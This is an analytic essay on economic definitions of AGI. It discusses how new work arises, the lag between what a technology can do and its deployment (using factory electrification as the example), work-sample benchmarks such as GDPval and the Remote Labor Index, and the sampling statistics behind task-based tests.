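New titles are only a rough guide to new work. "Wind turbine technician" and "sommelier" both entered the index long after 1940. A new technology created the first job, but restaurants had employed people to choose and serve wine well before that. An old title can also cover new work. Secretaries in 2018 had the same title as secretaries in 1940 but spent their days quite differently. The 60 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of tasks that are new, or how much of the work done in 2018 would have been beyond a machine that could do everything people did in 1940.

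Still, the figure allows a rough estimate of the pace. If 40 percent of employment was still in old titles after 78 years, and the change was steady, the share in old titles shrank by about 1.2 percent a year. At that rate, titles that did not exist in 2026 would account for about a fifth of employment in 2045 and half by about 2085. A system that can do all the work of 2026 but nothing that comes later would therefore meet a "most jobs" definition for almost 60 years.

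This calculation's weak point is its assumption of a steady rate. A system able to do all the work of 2026 would change what employers pay people for, perhaps much faster than anything invented between 1940 and 2018. The old work's share of economic value could also fall long before its share of job titles did, as in the example of desk work that becomes nearly free.

Autor and colleagues also found that new work appeared mostly in middle-paid production and clerical occupations from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Anyone who had extrapolated in 1980 from the previous 40 years would have expected most new work in the wrong occupations.

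Official forecasts are of little help in listing future work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead for several hundred occupations, but only for those already in its classification. Wind turbine technicians did not get their own entry until the 2010 revision, so projections from the early 2000s do not include them. Within a few years of that revision, the Bureau listed the occupation among the fastest-growing in the country.

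The Bureau also reviews its old projections, and has generally found that it predicted the direction of change correctly for most occupations but was often well off on the amount. Because the projections assume an economy near full employment, those it made just before the 2008 recession overstated total employment a decade later. Even a perfect record on named occupations would be little evidence of how well anyone can forecast occupations that have no name yet.

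### Togelius's argument and the race between tasks and machines

Togelius thinks that people seek out new work because of what machines can do, rather than simply coming across it as knowledge grows. If a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work, he argues, that work will lose much of its value, and people will mostly stop doing it and find other work. He considers it "preposterous" to claim that a technology could beat people at work they came up with in response to it. Someone living a thousand years ago could barely have imagined a world with few farmers and many financial controllers and rheumatologists.

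He also considers the reverse case, in which a language model is sent to the distant past with a computer and a large battery. It would have had little economic use, because it could not milk cows or bring in the harvest, and a poor economy can support only a few people or machines that give advice. Which work is valuable therefore depends on time and place, and he concludes that the economic definition of AGI may be even worse than the others.

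*The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, contains a model that lets us state the argument more exactly. In the model, the economy produces output by carrying out a range of tasks numbered from *N* − 1 to *N*, with higher numbers for newer and more complex tasks. Machines can do the tasks numbered up to *I*, and only people can do the rest. Automation raises *I*, and inventing new tasks raises *N*. Since the range always has a length of one, each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom, and the share of tasks that only people can do is *N* − *I*.

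If *N*(*t*) and *I*(*t*) are the values in year *t*, a fixed-date definition that requires every task of 2026 needs

*I*(*t*) ≥ *N*(2026) in some year *t*,

whereas an open-ended definition needs

*I*(*t*) ≥ *N*(*t*) in that year and in every later year.

These are minimum conditions, because *I* describes all the machines in the economy together, while AGI is supposed to be a single system. The open-ended condition is even stricter for a system that stops improving in 2026, because its own limit stays fixed while *N* keeps rising.

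Suppose that in 2026 *N* is 10 and *I* is 9.4, so machines can do 40 percent of tasks, and that both numbers rise by 0.02 a year. In 2056 *I* reaches 10, and machines can do everything that people did in 2026. They then satisfy a fixed-date definition that requires every task from 2026. But by then *N* is 10.6 and the tasks in use run from 9.6 to 10.6, so machines can do only 40 percent of them, the same share as in every year since 2026.

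Acemoglu and Restrepo give a reason why *I* and *N* might keep pace. Automation makes labour cheaper, which reduces the reward for automating more tasks and increases the reward for inventing new tasks for people. Under some conditions, the gap between *N* and *I* then settles at a constant size. But if machines are cheap enough to use in the long run, they end up doing every task.

The model allows Togelius's prediction as one possible outcome, but it isn't evidence for the prediction because it assumes that only people can do a new task at first. That was a reasonable assumption about looms and tractors, but whether it holds for AGI is the point in dispute. Autor and colleagues found mixed evidence for the economic mechanism in patent records. New job titles appeared faster in occupations where inventions added to what workers could produce, and more slowly in those where inventions automated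 their tasks. If displaced workers found new work, they often had to find it in a different occupation.

### Untestable or unsatisfiable

If Togelius is right, the open-ended definition is impossible to satisfy rather than untestable, because people will find work that they do better than whatever system a company presents.

But his reasons don't fully support that conclusion. They explain why new jobs would appear if there were still things machines couldn't do, but not why there will always be such things. The combine harvester replaced people only at harvesting, so those who lost their jobs could move into many other kinds of work. A system that could do everything people do now might leave them far fewer kinds, or none.

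One of Togelius's own examples also causes him difficulty. He lists software development among the jobs people took up after machines took over farm work. He also remarks that the AI systems now attracting attention are mostly good at work that became valuable recently, and programming is an obvious case. So the new work was safe from the farm machines but not from later ones. A system that keeps learning might come to do such new work itself, without anyone having to replace it with a later machine.

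Nobody can find out in 2026 whether gaps will remain in 2045. Without the premise that gaps will always remain, Togelius's argument shows only that the definition cannot be tested in advance, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Some system might satisfy the definition, though no one could tell at the time.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) examines whether the gaps could run out. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do. If there is, machines may eventually reach it, at which point they can do everything people can and wages collapse. If there is no limit, and enough of the tasks are very complex, there will always be enough work left for people,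 and wages may rise forever.

If complexity has a limit, an open-ended definition of AGI amounts to a fixed standard. A job that first appears in 2045 will be a new combination of tasks below the limit, so a system that has reached the limit can do those tasks without anyone having listed them. An examiner would still have to know where the limit is, and would have to assume that a system that can do each of the small tasks can do the whole job. The air traffic controllers are a reason to doubt that assumption.

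If complexity has no limit, a system with fixed ability cannot do every task, but it may still do most of them. Suppose the share of tasks more complex than level *x* is 1/*x*, for any *x* of 1 or more. A system that can handle tasks up to level 2 can do half of them. At level 10 it can do 90 percent and at level 100 it can do 99 percent, but no level covers all of them. Any system above level 2 meets a definition that requires "most" tasks, as long as the distribution stays the same. Togelius in effect predicts that the distribution will change, because economic value moves to whatever tasks the system cannot do.

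Nobody knows which case is the real one. A human brain is finite, which suggests a limit to what one person can do. But people work in teams, with tools and records that go back centuries, and it is much less clear that there is a limit to what they can do together.

### Jobs that people keep although machines are better

Togelius also infers that because people will have work, machines will be worse at it. This doesn't follow, even if people have as many jobs in 2045 as they do now. One reason is comparative advantage, a principle that economists usually apply to trade between countries. Suppose a computer can produce either 100 designs or 100 translations in an hour, and a person either 1 design or 10 translations. The computer is better at both. But it gives up one design for each translation it produces, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If there are not enough computers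 for all the work, it makes sense to use them for designs and let people translate.

This argument implies that people will always have something useful to do, but not that they can earn a living from it. Suppose a translator produces 10 translations an hour and a computer can produce them in a tenth of an hour. No employer would pay the translator more than that computing time costs. If an hour of computing costs $200, the translator can earn up to $20 an hour. If the price drops to $2, the limit is 20 cents. So comparative advantage can keep people employed at decent pay only while computing power is scarce relative to the work to be done. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows the same effect. Firms use machines only where they are cheaper, so people may still be doing tasks numbered below *I*.

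People may also keep jobs because customers want a person to do them. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gives the examples of a human therapist and a song sung by a person, and adds that societies may preserve some jobs because people find meaning in them. An examiner therefore could not tell from employment figures in 2045 whether machines had become better than people at the work, and would have to test the system directly. The figures would also lag behind what machines can do, because employers take time to adopt systems they could already use.

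Before running such a trial, the examiner would have to decide what the job consists of. If a singer's job is to produce a certain sound, a machine may do it better than any singer, whether or not anyone hires it. If the job requires a person to sing, no machine can do it, and a definition that requires machines to do every job can't be satisfied, for a reason unrelated to ability. The examiner would still have to choose if the definition had a date, since people already hire singers for weddings when they could play a recording.

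## Capability, deployment and the decades between them

If AGI is defined by its economic effect, a system that could do every job of 2026 would not count as AGI until employers were using it widely. That would take years, because hospitals, courts and factories would first need to change their rules, retrain their staff and work out what to use it for.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's new o3 model AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once a bomb had exploded, nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the bomb immediately affected the war. They expect that AGI will not arrive at an unmistakable moment or have an immediate effect.

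They read the charter's definition as describing a state of the world that depends at least as much on the products, rules and working methods around a system as on the system itself. For example, medical researchers have to run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not let AI systems do this, so no AI system can do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. They admit that the example may be extreme, but expect similar obstacles in virtually every occupation.

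Real work is messy, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could imitate it well enough to give a convincing result. They argue that we won't know whether a system could do the work, even in theory, until AI is in use everywhere. Electricity and computing took decades to spread through the economy because people had to develop useful products, train workers, reorganise firms and change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

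The medical example shows that a law can keep a system out of a job, but it does not show that the system's skill at that job is impossible to measure. A surgeon keeps her skill when she moves to a country where she is not licensed to operate. Human researchers also need an ethics committee's approval before they experiment on people, so a fair comparison would put the system under the same rules. If the ban never ended, waiting would not help, because AI systems would never build up a research record to judge.

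The claim about knowledge is harder to dismiss, but a system need not be deployed everywhere before it can be judged. Drug regulators judge whether a drug works before every patient has taken it. An examiner could likewise place a system in a few hundred randomly chosen workplaces and compare them with similar workplaces, which might take a year or two. Such a trial would show how the system performs in firms as they are now, but it might badly underestimate what the system could do in firms reorganised around it. The history of electricity suggests how large that difference can be.

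### Forty years of factory electrification

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors began driving factory machinery about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Yet David (1990) reports that in 1899 motors provided less than 5 percent of mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Devine (1983) estimates that steam engines still provided around 80 percent of factory drive at the turn of the century. Electricity's share was just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

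Those last two figures come from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), which traces much of the delay to the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly used them to turn sections of the old shafting, each driving a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to support them, so owners could build on a single storey, place machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the rest. But it did not pay to scrap a serviceable factory for these advantages. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, partly because political changes freed utilities from town governments and let them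 supply whole regions.

Productivity also rose late. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, and employers had begun to hire more selectively and keep workers longer.

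An engineer in 1883 could have measured an electric motor's power and efficiency in an afternoon, but no test of the motor could have shown how it would affect factories that nobody had yet designed. If the engineer had insisted on an economic criterion, such as electric motors driving most factory machinery, the result would have taken about 36 years and would have applied to different motors running on much cheaper electricity.

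This problem is worse with AI because developers replace their models so quickly. If firms need 20 years to adapt, they will end up adapting to the systems of 2046, and that year's economic figures will be of little use in judging whether a 2026 system was AGI. A definition based on economic effects can therefore be used to assess a technology, though only late, but hardly ever a particular system.

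Electrification is only one case, and its pace depended on the age of buildings, the price of electricity and the American labour market. "Decades" is a reasonable guess from precedent, but AI could spread faster, because an office can try a new model on the day of its release without putting up a new building.

### Code written and software released

If AI does spread faster anywhere, software development is a likely place, since programmers were among the first to use it heavily. Daniotti and three colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated code in over 30 million contributions to GitHub, a website where developers store and share their work. They estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent.

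Newer tools have had much larger effects on writing code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include fewer undetected AI users. The tools came in three generations: programs that complete a line of code, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

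| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work that remains at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified model with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong the effect is. Let *A* be the supply of code and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1, and let finished software be

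*Y* = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

where the exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code raises *Y* by 21 percent, and an infinite supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The data do not show whether the additional apps are poor or customers have yet to find them.

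These figures also do not establish what the AI systems can do. Developers may review AI-written code because agents are bad at reviewing, which would make the bottleneck a missing ability, or because company policy requires a person to sign off, which would make it a choice about deployment. The number of releases could be the same either way. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and Demirer and colleagues warn that other fields may differ, since generative AI has advanced furthest in software.

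### Potential instead of deployment

Morris and colleagues had already tried to separate ability from deployment in 2023. One of their six principles is that a definition of AGI should concern a system's potential, so it should be enough to demonstrate that the system can do the required tasks at the required level. "Could replace a given share of workers" would therefore be a better criterion than "has replaced" them, because laws and public attitudes can keep people in jobs that a system is able to do. They fault the charter for implying that a system has to produce economic value in actual use. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), builds on their levels with a cognitive framework, so it too concentrates on the systems rather than the economy.

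The choice of definition affects whether current systems count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It could not be judged under the economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, but the result for economic definitions follows almost directly from what they require.

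Narayanan and Kapoor accept the distinction that the principle relies on. They separate capability, which they call an intrinsic property of an AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Their disagreement with Morris and colleagues is therefore about whether tests can reveal the capabilities that matter at work.

Morris and colleagues themselves give some grounds for doubt. Another of their principles is ecological validity, which means that test tasks should resemble things people value in the real world. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as "Expert" because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But they add that it may have been only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. They therefore want tests that approximate performance in actual use. An examiner who follows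 both principles has to ignore laws that keep a system out of a workplace but account for the lack of skill of the people who work there. That is possible, but some obstacles are hard to classify. A hospital's outdated records system, for example, could be a barrier to deployment or part of the job that the AI has to handle.

### Abilities that nobody has exercised

Philosophers call a property such as fragility a disposition. A fragile glass would break if someone dropped it, even if no one ever does. If a capability is a disposition, a system may be able to do a job that no employer has ever given it.

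Harding and Sharadin develop an account of this type in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), although they present it as a conditional and do not use the word "disposition" for it. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model counts as trying to add two numbers if the aim of adding them best explains its output, whether or not it has a will. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would also answer 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it is not trying to add. A model that is adding changes its answer when the numbers change and keeps it when only the wording changes.

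Their full definition requires reliable success only under some set of background conditions. Their example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps that ability in a room too dark to use it. For a language model, the conditions include the phrasing of the task and the software around the model, and a better prompt often raises the score of an unchanged model. On this account, a legal ban on using AI systems as researchers is comparable to the dark room, because it prevents a system from using its ability but does not remove the ability.

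If a system can be tested under any set of conditions, it is easier to show that it has an ability than that it lacks one. Reliable success under one set is enough to show the ability, but a system that fails under ten sets might still succeed under an eleventh. Harding and Sharadin advise examiners to try several sets and conclude that the ability is missing if none works. That conclusion can be wrong. A factory owner in 1890 who had tried electric motors only on the old shafting could easily have decided that electricity had little to offer.

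The harder question is how we could know that something has a disposition if the conditions that would trigger it have never occurred. We know that an untouched glass is fragile because people have broken similar glasses and we understand why glass breaks. The evidence about AI is better in one way. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and its parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, so every exact copy is the same model, and a trial in one hospital tests the same system that another hospital would use. But nobody has a theory that predicts from a model's parameters how well it will do a job. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone leaves several explanations of a model's success open, and suggest that examiners may also have to look at its internal workings.

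How serious this is depends on which conditions are missing. For the medical researcher, an examiner could have the system design experiments and submit them to an ethics committee. People could then carry out the approved ones and compare the findings with those of human-designed studies. This would take years, but it would test much of what makes a good researcher. It would not test experimenting without approval, but that isn't part of a human researcher's job either.

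Other conditions arise only once many people use a system. A system that picks shares might beat the market while a single fund has it, and lose its advantage once every fund has it. One that negotiates contracts well with people might do badly against copies of itself. No examiner in 2026 can test a system in a hospital that has spent ten years reorganising around AI, just as nobody in 1883 could test a motor in a factory of the 1920s. Harding and Sharadin recommend that a test for a particular setting use the tasks and variations the model will meet there, but nobody yet knows what those will be in a workplace that does not exist.

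Morris and colleagues address untried tasks by arguing that if a system passes most of a broad benchmark, including new tasks that testers keep adding, its remaining failures will at some point be too unusual to matter in practice. That is reasonable for failures that testers could find by looking harder, but not for failures that appear only in conditions testers cannot create. To judge those, an examiner has to assume that results in today's workplaces carry over to reorganised ones. This bridging assumption about settings is more modest than the one about the jobs of 2045, because the tasks are already known and researchers could check part of the assumption in the firms that reorganise first.

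### Cunningham's literal reading

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay on the economics of AI, Cunningham defines AGI much more strictly, as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including tasks that require rare skills and physical work through a robot. He asks what would happen if such systems existed and leaves aside whether they ever will.

Cunningham treats AGI as additional labour that is interchangeable with people. He starts with the equivalent of 100 million workers and lets the number double every year. He calculates that output would grow by a third each year in a standard model where labour receives two thirds of income. The model implies faster growth, because doubling labour multiplies output by 2<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 1.59, even if capital stays the same. Once capital grew too, output would roughly double every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

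He also replies to people who expect AI to take decades to spread. Suppose adoption is so slow that the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate that would take 20 years to close half of a constant gap. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years. Actual output would by then be almost three times its starting level, because even 3.5 percent of so large a gap is a lot. If he is right, AI could have visible effects long before adoption is complete.

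This result assumes that firms without AGI do not hold back the others. Suppose instead that after five years, firms that accounted for 16 percent of output have adopted AGI and produce 32 times as much as before, while the other firms' output is unchanged. If the economy needs both groups' output, with the elasticity of substitution of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found in software, total output rises by only about 6 percent. An estimate from one industry may not apply to a whole economy, but the example shows that slow adoption could make the effect of even a very capable technology hard to detect in total output.

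Cunningham answers arguments about bottlenecks by saying that AGI can by definition replace human labour, so any bottleneck means that we are "still in the pre-AGI world". That follows if the bottleneck is a task that only people can do, but not in the example, where the slow firms could use AGI and haven't. He deals with regulation separately, arguing that such large gains would create very strong incentives to get around the rules. He may be right, but that is a prediction about politics that the definition does not guarantee.

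His wording is clearer than the charter's in one respect, because "every task" avoids arguments about what "most" means. But confirming that a system qualifies would take longer, since an examiner would have to rule out failure in even the rarest skills. The reasoning could also become circular. If people treat modest growth as proof of a remaining bottleneck, and the bottleneck as proof that AGI has not arrived, no growth figure could count against the prediction that AGI brings explosive growth.

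The solution is to identify the bottleneck and test the system on it directly. A software company could let agents review and release a random selection of its projects without human help, then compare the faults and user ratings with those of projects that people had reviewed. If the agents did just as well, the company would know within months that its own review policy was the obstacle.

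## Definitions limited to existing work or to a length of task

The software company in that trial could finish it because the projects already existed. An examiner could also finish a test for general AI if the definition covered only work that people do at a stated date. The examiner would obtain a list of that work, draw tasks from it and mark the results, without having to predict the jobs of 2045 or wait for employers to adopt the system.

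### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested in 2005 that researchers replace the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes meeting planner, roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), give the source as America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered that human-level AI can hardly mean anything less, since humans do all of them.

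A long list of jobs guards against an old mistake in AI research, which was to treat success at one task as a sign of general intelligence. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. The machines that later beat the best players were narrow systems. A developer can build a special program for one famous task far more easily than for 1,500 ordinary jobs.

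MIRI also points out that Nilsson changed his criterion partway through the article. He first required machines to perform the jobs, then required only that they be able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. He had therefore separated capability from deployment 18 years before Morris and colleagues made that separation a principle. His change also keeps a job on the list after employers stop hiring for it, so a system cannot pass merely because the jobs it was bad at have vanished.

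The examiner still has to compare the system with people, though. If nobody works as a proofreader in 2040, an examiner testing a system on the proofreading of 2026 will need manuscripts, corrected copies and some record of how good the corrections were. Someone has to collect these while proofreaders are still working.

Nilsson also argued for one general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose systems, according to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011). Without this condition, developers could satisfy his list after 50 years of writing ordinary software, with a separate program for each job, but few people would call the result AGI. If the system can be taught, however, the examiner must decide how much teaching to allow before the test, which Nilsson's list of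 jobs does not specify.

MIRI proposes to develop the test by fixing an official list of important jobs and producing a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. Somebody would have to write exams for some jobs on Nilsson's list, such as dishwasher and receptionist, which have no standard one. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that exams made for people could give misleading results for machines, because their designers wanted to tell human candidates apart and assumed that every candidate has the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a learner can recognise a child in a Halloween costume, but a machine would need a separate test for that. Davis adds that new technology often transforms a process instead of doing what people did, so human-level ability may be a poor guide to usefulness.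 That is a good reason not to use job exams to forecast economic effects, but it matters less for a definition that is only about whether a system can do the job.

Under a more recent version of the employment test, AI qualifies if it could automate 90 percent of the roles that people held in 2025. This version has the date and threshold that the charter lacks, but it also leaves open whether to count occupations or workers. A system that could do nine out of ten occupations might still be unable to clean, cook, drive or nurse, and those few occupations employ many people.

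A definition can also limit the list of tasks by field. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd recommends replacing the term "AGI" with more precise claims, for example that AI can automate AI research, or that it can do most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled person would charge. He excludes tasks that are valued partly because a human does them, such as some kinds of art, which removes the problem of the wedding singer. An examiner would still have to specify a date, because remote work also changes.

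### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Nilsson did not build his test, but two groups have since built tests from samples of paid work. OpenAI made the first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), to measure abilities before they appear in economic statistics. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. From the occupations in those sectors that they classed as mainly digital, they chose the ones with the highest total wages, which left 44 of the 831 occupations in their wage data. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and at least three people reviewed each one. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a set of slides. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

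For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human expert's, without being told which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that judges may sometimes have guessed which work was the AI's, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Judges rated the work of the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

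That score was further from equality than it looks, because ties count in the AI's favour. Suppose two equally good accountants do the same tasks and the judges call 10 percent of the comparisons a tie. Each accountant wins 45 percent, so with ties included each scores 55 percent. Since no expert could expect to score near 100 percent against an equal, a definition that requires AI to "outperform" people should not require it to win every comparison.

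The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI developed the second test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It consists of complete freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After filtering, and with some additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Trained evaluators decide whether the AI's work meets the client's brief as well as the professional's work does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

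| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experienced professionals, from their own work | Mostly freelancers on Upwork, from past projects |
| Number | 1,320 tasks, of which 220 formed the published comparison | 240 projects |
| Range | 44 digital occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories |
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, 11.5 at the median |
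| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Human baseline | The expert's own product | The paid professional's product |
| Best score at release | 47.6 percent (September 2025) | 2.5 percent (October 2025) |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 and puts Fable 5 at 16.1 percent, as does The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The two figures for Fable 5 differ by less than one project out of 240.

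Better models may not account for all of the rise. For the latest round, the testers gave each system up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The measured ability depends on such conditions, as Harding and Sharadin would expect.

The models in the original GDPval comparison are now several generations old. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has run newer models on GDPval tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. The number of turns measures how much work the models did, but doesn't show whether a client would prefer the result.

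The two tests came out about a month apart and both use real digital work, but the best score was 47.6 percent on one and 2.5 percent on the other. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of work. In their view, GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, while much of the freelance market is design, video, audio and 3D modelling. The tests also have different standards for passing. A claim that AI can do a certain percentage of today's work therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks. This is a practical example of Majumdar's point about task distributions.

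Neither list is close to Nilsson's. At least eight of his 22 jobs are mainly physical, and both tests leave out physical work. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require human interaction. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over a whole digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. For example, a good part of an accountant's job is getting the right files and working out what needs to be done, and a task that supplies the files and clear instructions doesn't test this. So even if there were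 no new work, an examiner who tests tasks would need a bridging assumption to reach a conclusion about jobs.

### How much a random sample proves

Nobody can test a system on all the work of 2026, but a random sample is enough for a firm conclusion about the rest. Suppose the system fails on a fraction *f* of the tasks on the list, and the examiner draws *n* of them at random. The chance that it passes all of them is

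(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *f*:

*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*.

With 300 tasks, *f* comes to 0.99 percent. An examiner who sees no failures in 300 random tasks can therefore conclude, at 95 percent confidence, that the system fails on less than 1 percent of the list. The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, fewer than five in a hundred such examiners would see no failures.

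The formula does not depend on the size of the list, so 300 tasks support the same conclusion about a list of 30,000 tasks or 30 billion. An unlimited number of tasks is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems, so long as the examiner can draw from all of them. Nilsson's 22 jobs would be a rather small sample even if he had picked them at random, since a perfect record on them would still allow a failure rate of almost 13 percent.

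It is much easier to establish that a system can do "most" of the tasks on a list than "nearly all" of them. Passing 165 of 300 random tasks is enough to conclude, at the same confidence, that a system can do more than half of the list. In principle, passing five random tasks in a row would be enough, because a system that fails half the time has only a 3 percent chance of passing all five.

Real marking is less reliable than the formula assumes. If markers wrongly reject one good result in a hundred, a system that never fails has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect record on 300 tasks. Pairs of experts comparing GDPval products agreed 71 percent of the time, so such errors would be common. A sensible examiner would allow some failures and accept a weaker conclusion. With three failures in 300, for example, the limit would be about 2.6 percent.

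The sample must also be random, and neither test's sample quite is. The published part of GDPval has five tasks from each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it, so a conclusion about all 44 occupations would require weighting the results. Mazeika and colleagues collected 550 projects from freelancers and discarded most of them, for instance because evaluators could not open the files. If one treats the remaining 240 as a random sample anyway, Fable 5's true rate is between about 12 and 21 percent, but only for projects that would pass the same filtering.

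Another problem, according to *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, is that AI teams end up tuning their models to published test sets, at least indirectly. A system might then pass 300 published tasks but do much worse on the rest of the list. The examiner can avoid this by fixing the list, keeping the sampled tasks secret, and drawing a new sample for each system. The Remote Labor Index partly does this by withholding 230 of its projects.

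### When a result from 2026 stops being informative

A finding that a system fails on less than 1 percent of tasks applies only to the task distribution the examiner sampled. That is enough for a fixed-date definition, and no later event can change the result. But a regulator or an employer may want to know how long the result will still indicate how well the system does work in general.

Suppose that in some later year a share *q* of all work is unlike anything the examiner tested, while the rest has the same mix of tasks as before. In the worst case, the system fails at all the new work, and, as with the shifts that Majumdar considers, its overall failure rate can be as high as

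(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q*.

If *q* is 20 percent, this comes to 0.8 percent plus 20 percent, or 20.8 percent. A result that supported "nearly all work" in 2026 no longer supports it, even though the system is as good as before. The result still supports "most work" until *q* reaches about 49.5 percent.

How long that takes depends on how fast new work arrives. Autor and colleagues estimate that 60 percent of American employment was in job titles introduced over the previous 78 years. At the rate this implies, *q* reaches 49.5 percent after about 58 years. For a system that only just met the 90 percent version of Nilsson's test, the period is about 50 years.

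These figures are based on the assumptions that new job titles represent new tasks and that the rate stays constant. If AI made work change ten times as fast, the 58 years would shrink to about six. The calculation also leaves out shifts within old work, which could raise the 1 percent even without any new work.

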